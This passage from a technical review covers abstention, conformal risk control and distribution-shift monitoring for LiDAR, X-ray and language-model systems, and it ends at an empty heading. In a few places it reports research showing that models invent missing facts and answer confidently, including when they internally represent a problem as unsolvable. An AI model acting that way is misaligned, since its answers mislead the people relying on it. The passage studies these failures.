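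At the 1% limit, only the shift from nuScenes to KITTI with the box-difference score failed in all five random splits of the data. Two of the distance shifts failed in some splits, and no weather shift failed. At the exploratory 10% limit, shifts to distant cars and to rain failed in at least four of the five splits for at least one score.

The table shows four moves that failed at some limit, each with one of the two scores. AUROC here measures how well the score separates wrong detections from correct ones, and the last column covers all detections before the threshold rejects any.

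| Move | AUROC | Share of detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, the share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%, with a threshold chosen for the 10% limit, even though the AUROC did not fall. One reason is that the detector made more mistakes in rain. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones in any weather. If 33% of all detections are wrong, 7.6% of the accepted ones will be wrong, and if 42% are wrong, 10.8% will be, although the score separates correct from wrong detections equally well in both cases. The wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames, which raised the average further. Rain itself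 may not be the cause, since the rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic.

The move to KITTI failed instead because the score's values were lower there. A threshold chosen for the 10% limit on nuScenes accepted about 25% of KITTI's wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes. The AUROC alone would have suggested an improvement, because the score separated correct from wrong detections better on KITTI.

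Some thresholds met the 1% limit after being moved to a different condition, but they kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Some could meet it while keeping almost none, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as 0% wrong. Thresholds chosen and used in the same condition did little better, keeping a median of at most 33%. Every rejected correct detection is a real car that the vehicle's planning software doesn't receive. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second target for missed objects.

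### Frames and recorded sequences

In the results so far, every frame counts as an independent case. But consecutive labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show mostly the same cars, so a detector that misplaces a parked car in one frame may also misplace it in the next ten. Patel and Jung therefore repeated the analysis with whole recordings as the independent cases. The nuScenes test data contain 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each, and the KITTI data contain 45 drives.

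| What counts as one case | Tests with a clear result | Undecided or no threshold found |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 168 of 240 | 72 |
| Recorded sequence | 5 of 240 | 235 |

All five clear results were passes at the 10% limit. A 1% limit required 299 error-free cases to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, because the test allowed only half the chance of a wrong conclusion. The nuScenes recordings provided 68 for choosing the threshold and 67 for testing it. Even if all 67 test recordings were error-free, they would show only that the error rate was below about 5.4%. The test data included only 9 to 12 recordings in rain, and ten without an error would show only that the rate in rain was below about 31%.

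Counting recordings shows that the failures found by counting frames have weaker statistical support than they appear to. It doesn't prove that the thresholds were safe in the new conditions, because most tests had too little data for a conclusion either way. Before sending out a test car, a developer can calculate how many recordings are needed.

Patel and Jung suggest two ways to handle known changes. A developer can choose a threshold for each condition, but then the car has to recognise the condition. It can get a detection's distance from the box, but it needs a separate signal for rain. Alternatively, the developer can choose a single threshold that passes the test in every condition, though this usually rejects more detections in the easier ones. If a change is unexpected, the thresholds stay the same until someone notices it, perhaps through a statistical test for drift.

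### Reweighting the calibration cases

If only the mix of inputs changes, the hospital can give more weight to the calibration films that resemble its new patients. Tibshirani and colleagues weight each film by

w(x) = (density of x among new inputs) / (density of x among calibration inputs)

and then choose the conformal threshold from the weighted scores. Suppose 10% of the calibration patients are over 80, but they make up 50% of the new patients. Each older patient's film gets a weight of 5 and each younger patient's about 0.56.

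They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The intervals contained it 90.2% of the time without a shift, but only 82.2% after an artificial shift in the inputs. Using the correct weights raised this to 90.8%.

The results also varied more from one trial to the next, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate. A common estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw². In the example with older patients, 1,000 calibration films would have an effective sample size of only about 360.

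The method needs the weights, which were known exactly in the airfoil test. A hospital would have to estimate them from unlabelled new films, for example with a second classifier like POSCOD's. The method also requires the relation between film and diagnosis to stay the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar correction for cases where diseases become more or less common but still look the same. Neither correction helps with a disease or kind of image missing from the calibration data, because there are no old cases to reweight.

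### Recalibrating as data arrive

A hospital will probably update its threshold as radiologists diagnose more films. The guarantee can fail at each update, so one that holds with 90% probability at each update doesn't hold with 90% probability for all of them together. Hultberg and colleagues prove that with the usual corrections, the true error rate will almost surely exceed the limit infinitely often if the updates continue forever.

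Their "anytime-valid" method keeps the error rate within the limit at every sample size at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. It does so by leaving a larger safety margin. For split conformal prediction with 500 calibration cases, a 10% limit on misses and δ = 10%, their formulas give these requirements:

| Guarantee | Highest miss rate allowed on the calibration cases |
|---|---|
| On average | 9.8% |
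| With 90% probability at this sample size | 6.4% |
| With 90% probability at every sample size | 5.4% |

The margin shrinks as the data grow. The method requires independent cases from one distribution and a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. It can allow for a shift between the calibration data and new cases only if the weights are known. It doesn't protect against a distribution that keeps changing while the hospital collects its data.

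### Guaranteeing a minimum coverage

The LiDAR thresholds show that a system can meet an error limit by accepting very few inputs. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore guarantees a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage together. It also gives a lower bound on the system's overall value after subtracting a penalty for abstaining. If no threshold meets the requirements, the method returns "infeasible". The guarantee holds for independent cases from an unchanged distribution.

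*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies the same two guarantees, on error rate and coverage, under covariate shift. Checking the error rate requires labelled cases from the old distribution, reweighted to resemble the new one. Checking coverage requires only unlabelled new cases, because the system can count how many it accepts without knowing whether its answers are right.

The closer the coverage target is to the highest coverage possible at the permitted error rate, the more data the guarantee needs. If that maximum is 60%, guaranteeing 55% takes roughly four times as much data of each kind as guaranteeing 50%, because the gap to the maximum is half as large. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the number of labelled cases needed grew at almost exactly this rate.

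The designer's knowledge of the weights matters even more. Liu and colleagues prove that if the designer knows only that no weight exceeds some maximum, no method can give the joint guarantee in every case, however much data it has. Their practical version requires the designer to divide the inputs into groups in advance and assumes that the shift changes only how common each group is. It then estimates one weight per group.

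Liu and colleagues compared the two versions in 1,024 simulated settings. The method certified a threshold in 583 of them with exact weights, but in only 8 with estimated weights. Neither version issued a false certificate, while simpler methods without the joint guarantee often violated at least one of the requirements. Liu and colleagues also tested the version with estimated weights on a question-answering system that moved from the SQuAD dataset to news articles. It certified no threshold, and a later analysis estimated that the required coverage was unattainable at the permitted error rates.

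## Abstention by language models

Out-of-distribution inputs are hard to define for a language model. Unlike the X-ray classifier, which has two labels and a known set of training films, a language model can receive and write any text, and its training data covers much of the internet. How familiar a question looks is also a poor guide to whether the model can answer it. Almost every long prompt is new word for word, yet models answer many of them well, while an ordinary question can require a fact the model never learned. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the DeepSeek-V3 model three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates.

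Researchers usually ask whether the model can give a reliable answer, and the right fallback depends on why it can't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes six situations that call for abstention, including false premises, missing details and questions that nobody can answer. Other questions have a clear answer but are too hard for the model. When Kalai's group asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, correctly counted one.

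| Problem | Example | Useful fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | A little-known person's birthday | A web search |
| The fact changed after training | The current holder of an office | A web search |
| The question omits a detail | The dose for a dog at 5 mg/kg, with no weight given | A question to the user |
| The premise is false | The year of Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize (she won two) | A correction |
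| The task exceeds the model's skill | Counting letters | A stronger model or a program |
| Nobody knows the answer | What Socrates ate on his tenth birthday | A statement that nobody knows |

### Signals that an answer may be wrong

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer scores 0.81 and a 20-token answer scores 0.12. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities corrects for length but not for wording, because the model still splits probability between answers such as "1912" and "It was 1912" that mean the same thing.

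Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, deals with wording by comparing meanings. The system samples several answers to the same question and groups those that imply each other, using a language model to judge. If a share p(c) of the answers falls in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose the system samples five answers to each of two questions.

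| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | "1912", "In 1912", "It was 1912", "The year 1912", "1912, I believe" | "1912", "In 1912", "It was 1912", "1915", "1921" |
| Entropy, counting each wording separately | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Groups by meaning | 5 | 3, 1, 1 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0.95 |

A threshold of 0.5 would accept the first answer and withhold both the second and the three different birthdays, whose entropy is 1.10. But a model that always answered "2" to the letter-counting question would have an entropy of zero and still be wrong.

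Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simpler version on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The figures below are calculated from the scores they report.

| Model | Coverage | Selective risk | Coverage with the check | Selective risk with the check |
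|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 28% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 47% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 45% | 54% | 37% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models but only a third of Claude's. It also removed some correct answers from every model.

Using the model's own statements about its certainty takes less compute, but unprompted hedges such as "probably" are weak evidence. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge, and that hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. Its figures imply that withholding every hedged answer would cut the error rate only from about 44% to 40%.

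Asking a model to state its confidence as a number can work better. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about videos and stated its confidence in each answer. Raising the confidence threshold for accepting an answer cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, at 63.7% coverage. When the model received 6 frames per video instead of up to 18, its median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and the paper concludes that the model's confidence does not reflect how much evidence it has. However, the same threshold still gave an error rate of about 9% with fewer frames, while coverage fell to 53.7%. A fallback trigger should work this way, with the model abstaining more often when evidence is missing, though the error rate may have held steady partly because many questions needed only a few frames.

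Engineers with access to a model's internals can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text). For activations h, a typical probe computes

chance that the answer is wrong = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where training on labelled examples sets w and b. A probe can pick up information missing from the written answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, yet often don't abstain when it isn't. Like the monitors trained on past failures, a probe may do worse on kinds of question that were not in its training examples.

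### The argument that tests reward guessing

Kalai's group traces confident errors to two stages of training. The first, pretraining, teaches a model to imitate text. Suppose 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of new birthday questions will then concern people whose birthdays never appeared. A model that imitates text will often state a date for them anyway, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If s is the share of facts that appear once and N is the number of training examples, Kalai and colleagues proved that with 99% probability

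error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures one kind of miscalibration. With s = 20%, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18%. The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so it covers birthdays but not grammar. It also doesn't make such errors inevitable in a finished product, since a model that always replies "I don't know" never makes one. Such a model would have a large δ.

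Later training could teach models to abstain, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers choose models partly by these scores, so a change that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse. Kalai and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o4-mini, which answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini on one factual test but also gave far more wrong answers.

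Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p > t. For t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. This is Chow's rule with a referral cost of 1 − t.

The argument proves that guessing raises test scores, but not that test scores are the main reason models guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests that models also guess because the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones. Better benchmarks would not remove that preference. Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers is also not enough if its confidence is inaccurate. In the 2026 experiment, with stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the agreement check, so they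 would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence target.

### How reasoning training affects abstention

AbstentionBench offers more direct evidence that rewards for correct answers discourage abstention. It combines 20 datasets, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some are maths and science problems from which the researchers deleted necessary facts. The main measure is recall, or how often the model abstained when it should have.

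Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, to isolate the effect of reasoning training. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on maths and science. When a question lacked necessary facts, they often invented them and solved the resulting problem. Raising one reasoning model's limit from 512 to 4,096 reasoning tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, while abstention stayed level or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

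The team also tested versions of the model Tülu that its developers had released from each stage of training. Tülu abstained less after the stage that rewards answers a program can check. This fits the incentive argument, although the incentive here is the training reward rather than public benchmarks. Training on example answers had already made Tülu worse at noticing missing context, so the reward can't be the only cause.

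The models' written reasoning often mentioned uncertainty that their final answers omitted. A fallback trigger could therefore use the reasoning, but checking it also caused more false alarms, especially for a model trained to produce long passages of self-questioning. Instructions describing when to abstain improved recall with little loss of precision. All these figures are limited by the software that identified abstentions, which agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, and by the age of the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

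### Results for models of late 2026

Newer models do much better on factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) scores models from −100 to 100, adding a point for each right answer, subtracting one for each wrong answer and ignoring abstentions. The best model at the test's launch in November 2025 scored 4.8. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

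Models with similar scores can behave very differently. The table below is derived from published scores, accuracies and "hallucination rates" (wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right). The figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an older model, come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* and use the earlier questions. Selective risk here leaves out partly correct answers.

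| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Selective risk | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 6% | 43% | −67 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% | 45 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model listed, but Gemini 4 Carbon is much safer where errors have serious consequences. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

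This test measures factual recall, so a good score doesn't show that a model will notice a missing detail or a false premise. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models gave 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context. Only 27 of these answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context, and 52% were wrong.

### Conformal abstention for written answers

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) combined agreement among sampled answers with conformal methods to limit how often a model gives a wrong answer. The designer can use conformal risk control to set a threshold on semantic entropy, as the hospital did with confidence. The limit again applies to the rate of wrong answers across all questions, including those the system declines to answer.

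Text allows partial abstention, which Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) used to remove doubtful claims from long answers.

1. Split each of 99 calibration answers into separate claims, and give each claim a confidence score.
2. Check the claims, and record the highest score of any false claim in each answer.
3. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. In a new answer, keep only claims that score above 0.8.

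If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, there is at least a 90% chance that every remaining claim is true. A biography whose four claims score 0.98, 0.93, 0.70 and 0.40 would be cut to two sentences. A weak confidence score might leave no claims.

Calibration also requires labeling each answer as correct or incorrect. Designers often use another language model for this, and the guarantee then applies to correctness as judged by that model. If the model approves some false claims, the true error rate can exceed the limit.

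### Cascades

In a cascade, a small model tries every question first and passes the difficult ones to a larger model. Suppose the small model uses 1 unit of compute per question and the large one uses 20. If the small model answers 70% of the questions itself, the cascade uses an average of 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units per question.

| System | Error on the easier 70% | Error on the harder 30% | Total error | Cost per question |
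|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 4% | 40% | 14.8% | 1 |
| Large model only | 3% | 20% | 8.1% | 20 |
| Cascade | 4% | 20% | 8.8% | 7 |

The cascade, in which a small model passes some questions to a large one, costs about a third as much as the large model alone and makes only slightly more errors. Its success depends on choosing those questions by how much more likely the large model is to answer them correctly, which the small model's confidence only partly indicates.

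| Question | Small model's chance of being right | Large model's chance of being right | Gain from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure birthday | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| A hard algebra problem | 55% | 95% | 40 points |
| A question in the small model's specialty | 50% | 40% | −10 points |

A confidence threshold sends the birthday question to the large model first, though the large model barely helps with it. A threshold of 52% also sends the specialist question, which makes the answer worse, but not the algebra problem. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that a separately trained rule for handing over questions can do better if the large model is a specialist, the labels are noisy or the data shift. Liu and colleagues cite the result on shifted data as a reason for certifying question-answering systems under shift.

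Passing unanswerable questions to a larger model may not help. In AbstentionBench, Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall for abstention. To handle such questions, a cascade needs a way to reach the user as well as a larger model.

### Agents that should stop and ask

An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or booking travel, and one wrong guess can spoil the steps that follow. If a task has 30 independent steps and the agent has a 1% chance of an undetected wrong guess at each, it will make at least one such guess in 26% of tasks. Asking too readily is also a problem, because a 5% chance of an unnecessary question at each step means the agent needlessly interrupts someone in 79% of tasks.

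Tests with single questions suggest that models ask too rarely. Besides the 5.7% figure above, AbstentionBench found recall close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Tests of agents can also discourage asking. SWE-bench, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for abstention, checks whether a software fix passes a set of tests, so an agent that stops to ask about an ambiguous request scores the same as one that breaks the program. Some tests now penalise bad guesses. Artificial Analysis says its version of a legal benchmark gives no credit to work containing a material fabrication, even if it meets every other criterion.

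*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposes several next actions and gives each a probability, and the robot asks a person if the prediction set contains more than one action. For example, if a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it might keep both options and ask which to use. For tasks with many steps, the developer has to calibrate on whole tasks, because steps within a task depend on each other, as frames within a LiDAR recording do. By the earlier calculation, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of tasks contain an undetected wrong guess would take at least 299 complete tasks with no such guess.

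## Detecting a shift across many cases

A certified threshold can fail when new cases stop resembling the calibration cases. A hospital can watch for this by examining many films together, because a change too small to notice in one film can be obvious in a thousand. Averaging tends to cancel out random differences between films, but not a shift that pushes every film in the same direction.

Suppose the X-ray system's novelty score has a standard deviation of 1, and a new machine raises its mean by 0.1. A threshold that flags 5% of the old films flags 6.1% of the new ones, and the AUROC for telling a new film from an old one is only 0.53. But the mean of 2,000 films typically varies by 1/√2,000 ≈ 0.022 from batch to batch. The rise of 0.1 is about 4.5 times that, and chance alone would produce a rise that large in about four batches per million.

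If the hospital knows the old mean precisely, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 10.8/d² independent films to detect a shift of d standard deviations 95% of the time. That is 11 films for a shift of 1 standard deviation, about 1,080 for 0.1 and about 4,330 for 0.05.

### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two batches would be if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between the two batches' cumulative shares. If 40% of old films and 46% of new ones score below 0.9, the gap at that point is 0.06. A gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 0.043 with 2,000 films in each batch, or 0.136 with 200 in each. The test can also detect a change in the spread of the scores even when their mean stays the same.

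An image has thousands of pixel values, so engineers usually reduce it to a few numbers before testing for a shift. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways to do this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with ten kinds of artificial shift. The best method overall used the classifier's label probabilities. It ran one Kolmogorov-Smirnov test per label and raised an alarm if any of the ten p-values fell below 0.5%, a tenth of the usual 5%. Another method trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, and raised an alarm if that classifier beat chance on images it hadn't seen. Neither method needs correct labels for the new images.

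| Test and type of shift | Detected with 10 new images | With 100 | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities, all shifts | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, all shifts | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Old-or-new classifier, all shifts | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Label probabilities, large shifts | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Label probabilities, small shifts | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
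| Label probabilities, only 10% of images altered | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

The last row suggests that a detector that scores each input separately may do better when only a few images are strange, as Rabanser and colleagues point out.

A shift can also be statistically clear but harmless. In one experiment, the new photographs showed familiar objects from angles missing from the training set. The two-sample test detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. The researchers even found a harmless shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes slant slightly differently.

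One proposed way to judge the harm from a shift is to label only the images that the old-or-new classifier most confidently calls new, then check the original model's answers on those. This required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images. Because the method picks the most unusual images, accuracy on them may be lower than on the whole batch.

### Tracking the error rate

A hospital that tests for a shift every week will eventually get a false alarm. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one in a year of independent weekly tests is 93%. Dividing the 5% among the 52 weeks keeps the chance for the whole year below 5% but makes each test much less sensitive.

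Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that a hospital can check after every film. It responds only to a rise in the model's error rate (or another bounded loss) beyond a chosen tolerance:

1. Compute an upper limit on the model's error rate from old labelled films.
2. After each new labelled film, update a lower limit on the new error rate. This limit has to be valid at all times at once.
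3. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

If each limit has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Suppose the model got 5% of 1,000 old films wrong. In a simulation with a sample of that size, the allowance for chance was about 2.5 points, which would put the upper limit on the old error rate at 7.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds once the lower limit on the new error rate passes 12.5%.

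The test separated harmful from harmless changes in ways people might not expect. On handwritten digits, moving the digit within the image was the only one of three distortions that consistently harmed the network, even though it looks trivial. On CIFAR-10 photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently reduced set coverage by more than the 5-point tolerance.

If the distribution may keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent problem. If a model reads 10,000 films with a 5% error rate and the rate then jumps to 15%, it has to read another 30,000 films before its running average reaches 12.5%. Starting a new test at every film avoids this, but false alarms then become inevitable in the long run, and the designer can control only the average time between them. *Sequential change detection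 via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected detection delay is shorter when the error rate rises more.

### Betting that something has changed

Conformal martingales also monitor continuously. They use conformal p-values, which reflect how each new case ranks among earlier ones and are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed. The monitor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on each p-value before computing it. For instance, a bet that the p-value, p, will be small multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, so 1 unit becomes 1.4 if p is 0.1 and 0.6 if p is 0.9.

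While there is no shift, the bets are fair, so the money doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches c units is then at most 1/c, so an alarm set at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever going off when there is no shift. If a shift spreads the p-values evenly between 0 and 0.5, the money reaches 100 units after about 21 cases. Vladimir Vovk's group proposed using such alarms to signal when to retrain a model in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021).

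The method needs labels if it ranks cases by the size of the model's error, but not if it ranks them by distance to the nearest earlier film. The bettor also needs a guess about what to bet on. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes monitors that revise this guess as data arrive. These monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones on three datasets, including one from software that writes clinical notes.

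Podkopaev and Ramdas found serious weaknesses in the original approach. In their simulations, martingales that started after a harmful shift failed to detect it, because all the cases being compared came from the new distribution. Martingales also grew similarly under slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift. After a real shift, a martingale's value can start to shrink as cases from the new distribution become typical.

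*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addressed some of this by reweighting the old cases to match mild changes in the inputs, like the weighted conformal thresholds described earlier. Its monitor raises an alarm only when reweighting no longer explains the data. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old data. If only the first monitor does, the relation between input and label has probably changed.

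They tested detection speed on three datasets after that relation had changed. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, the new monitor detected the change after an average of 116 to 190 cases, and risk tracking after 537 to 803. When they instead set both methods to average 20,000 cases between false alarms, the new monitor's lead was much smaller, and on one dataset risk tracking was slightly faster. These results don't contradict the earlier failures, because Prinster and colleagues gave their monitor a large calibration set from before the shift.

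### Waiting for labels

The delays in that comparison are all measured in labelled cases. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, note that diagnoses can take days, weeks or months to arrive. If a system reports normal films by itself, the films it accepts may never get a label, because no radiologist reads them. The films that the trigger hands over do get labels, but they are the hardest cases, so they provide little information about the accepted ones.

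The hospital therefore has to send a random sample of accepted films to a radiologist. If it accepts 100 films a day and checks 5% of them, it gets five labels a day. Collecting 116 labels takes about 23 days, and collecting 537 takes more than three months. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tries to reduce the number of true labels needed by combining them with labels that a model predicts.

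Disagreement-based tests need no new labels. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains further classifiers to agree with the deployed one on old data and to disagree with it as often as possible on new data. If such a classifier can disagree on 8% of unseen old films but 40% of new ones, the training data no longer determine the diagnosis for many patients, though the deployed model might still be right about them. The test also assumes a covariate shift, so it can't detect a change in the relation between film and diagnosis. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a version that doesn't need the training data during monitoring, although its detection rates varied more from run to run.

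| Method | Labels for new cases | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on features or outputs | None | The inputs or outputs have changed |
| Risk tracking | Needed, but can arrive late | The error rate has risen beyond the tolerance |
| Conformal martingale | Depends on how it ranks cases | New cases no longer look like old ones |
| Disagreement-based test | None | The old data leave many new answers open |

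### Predicting accuracy without labels

Other methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on new data directly. Average thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old films above it equals the model's accuracy on those films. If the model is right on 90% of old films and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of them, the threshold is 0.7. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 75% of new films, the predicted accuracy is 75%. Another method, agreement, bases its estimate on how often separately trained models give the same answer.

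*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models on 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, it scored how well a method's predictions ranked the models by true accuracy, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (correct order). A method counted as effective if it scored above 0.7.

| New data | Average thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
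|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet with artificial corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most earlier studies had used artificial corruptions, which turn out to be easier. On the chest X-rays, taken from the group on which models usually did worst, several methods ranked the models in almost the reverse order. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident in such groups because they have learned a misleading shortcut, the same problem that made abstention harm some groups. Even a good ranking would help a hospital more in choosing between models than in telling whether its own model has become unsafe.

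### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Kore and colleagues tested monitoring on a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. They used a classifier for 14 findings and 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 in a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The classifier's average AUROC barely changed when the disease arrived, but a two-sample test on image features and classifier outputs detected the disease's arrival and the end of the first wave, though with a delay.

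Both measures may have been working correctly. The 14 findings did not include COVID-19, so the AUROC could stay level if the model still recognised those findings, even if it missed signs of the new disease. An average over 14 findings can also hide a change in one of them. The correct labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and a shift could affect this labelling too.

Drift can also make the performance check inaccurate. Suppose a model misreads 8% of men's films and 20% of women's, and each month the hospital checks films from 90 men and 10 women because its patients were once 90% men. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If the patient mix reverses but the hospital keeps sampling the same way, the measured rate stays at 9.2% while the true rate rises to 18.8%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue for monitoring the inputs alongside performance.

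Their tests needed many films. With 4,000 films in each batch, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when that increase reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. The test detected an increase in men only when it reached 40%, and with 500 films per batch it missed the increase altogether. A clinic the size of the Singapore polyclinic, with 300 to 450 films a month, would need 9 to 13 months to collect 4,000.

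A test on a model's internal features can raise an alarm even when the model's outputs haven't changed. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that the last layer ignores, so all 18 outputs stayed the same. A test on the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the logits raised none.

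They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring and darkening them. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit test in 52%. At the median, about 87% of the change in the features had no effect on the five logits under study.

The best signal for predicting harm depended on how harm was measured. The average change in the model's probabilities best predicted the rise in the Brier score, the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. A feature-based signal best predicted the fall in AUROC, while the average change in probabilities did worse than guessing the average fall. Both classifiers were weaker than the researchers had planned to accept, but two stronger ones gave the same main result.

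Stable outputs don't prove safety either, because a new disease can produce the same outputs as a healthy chest.

### What an alarm can trigger

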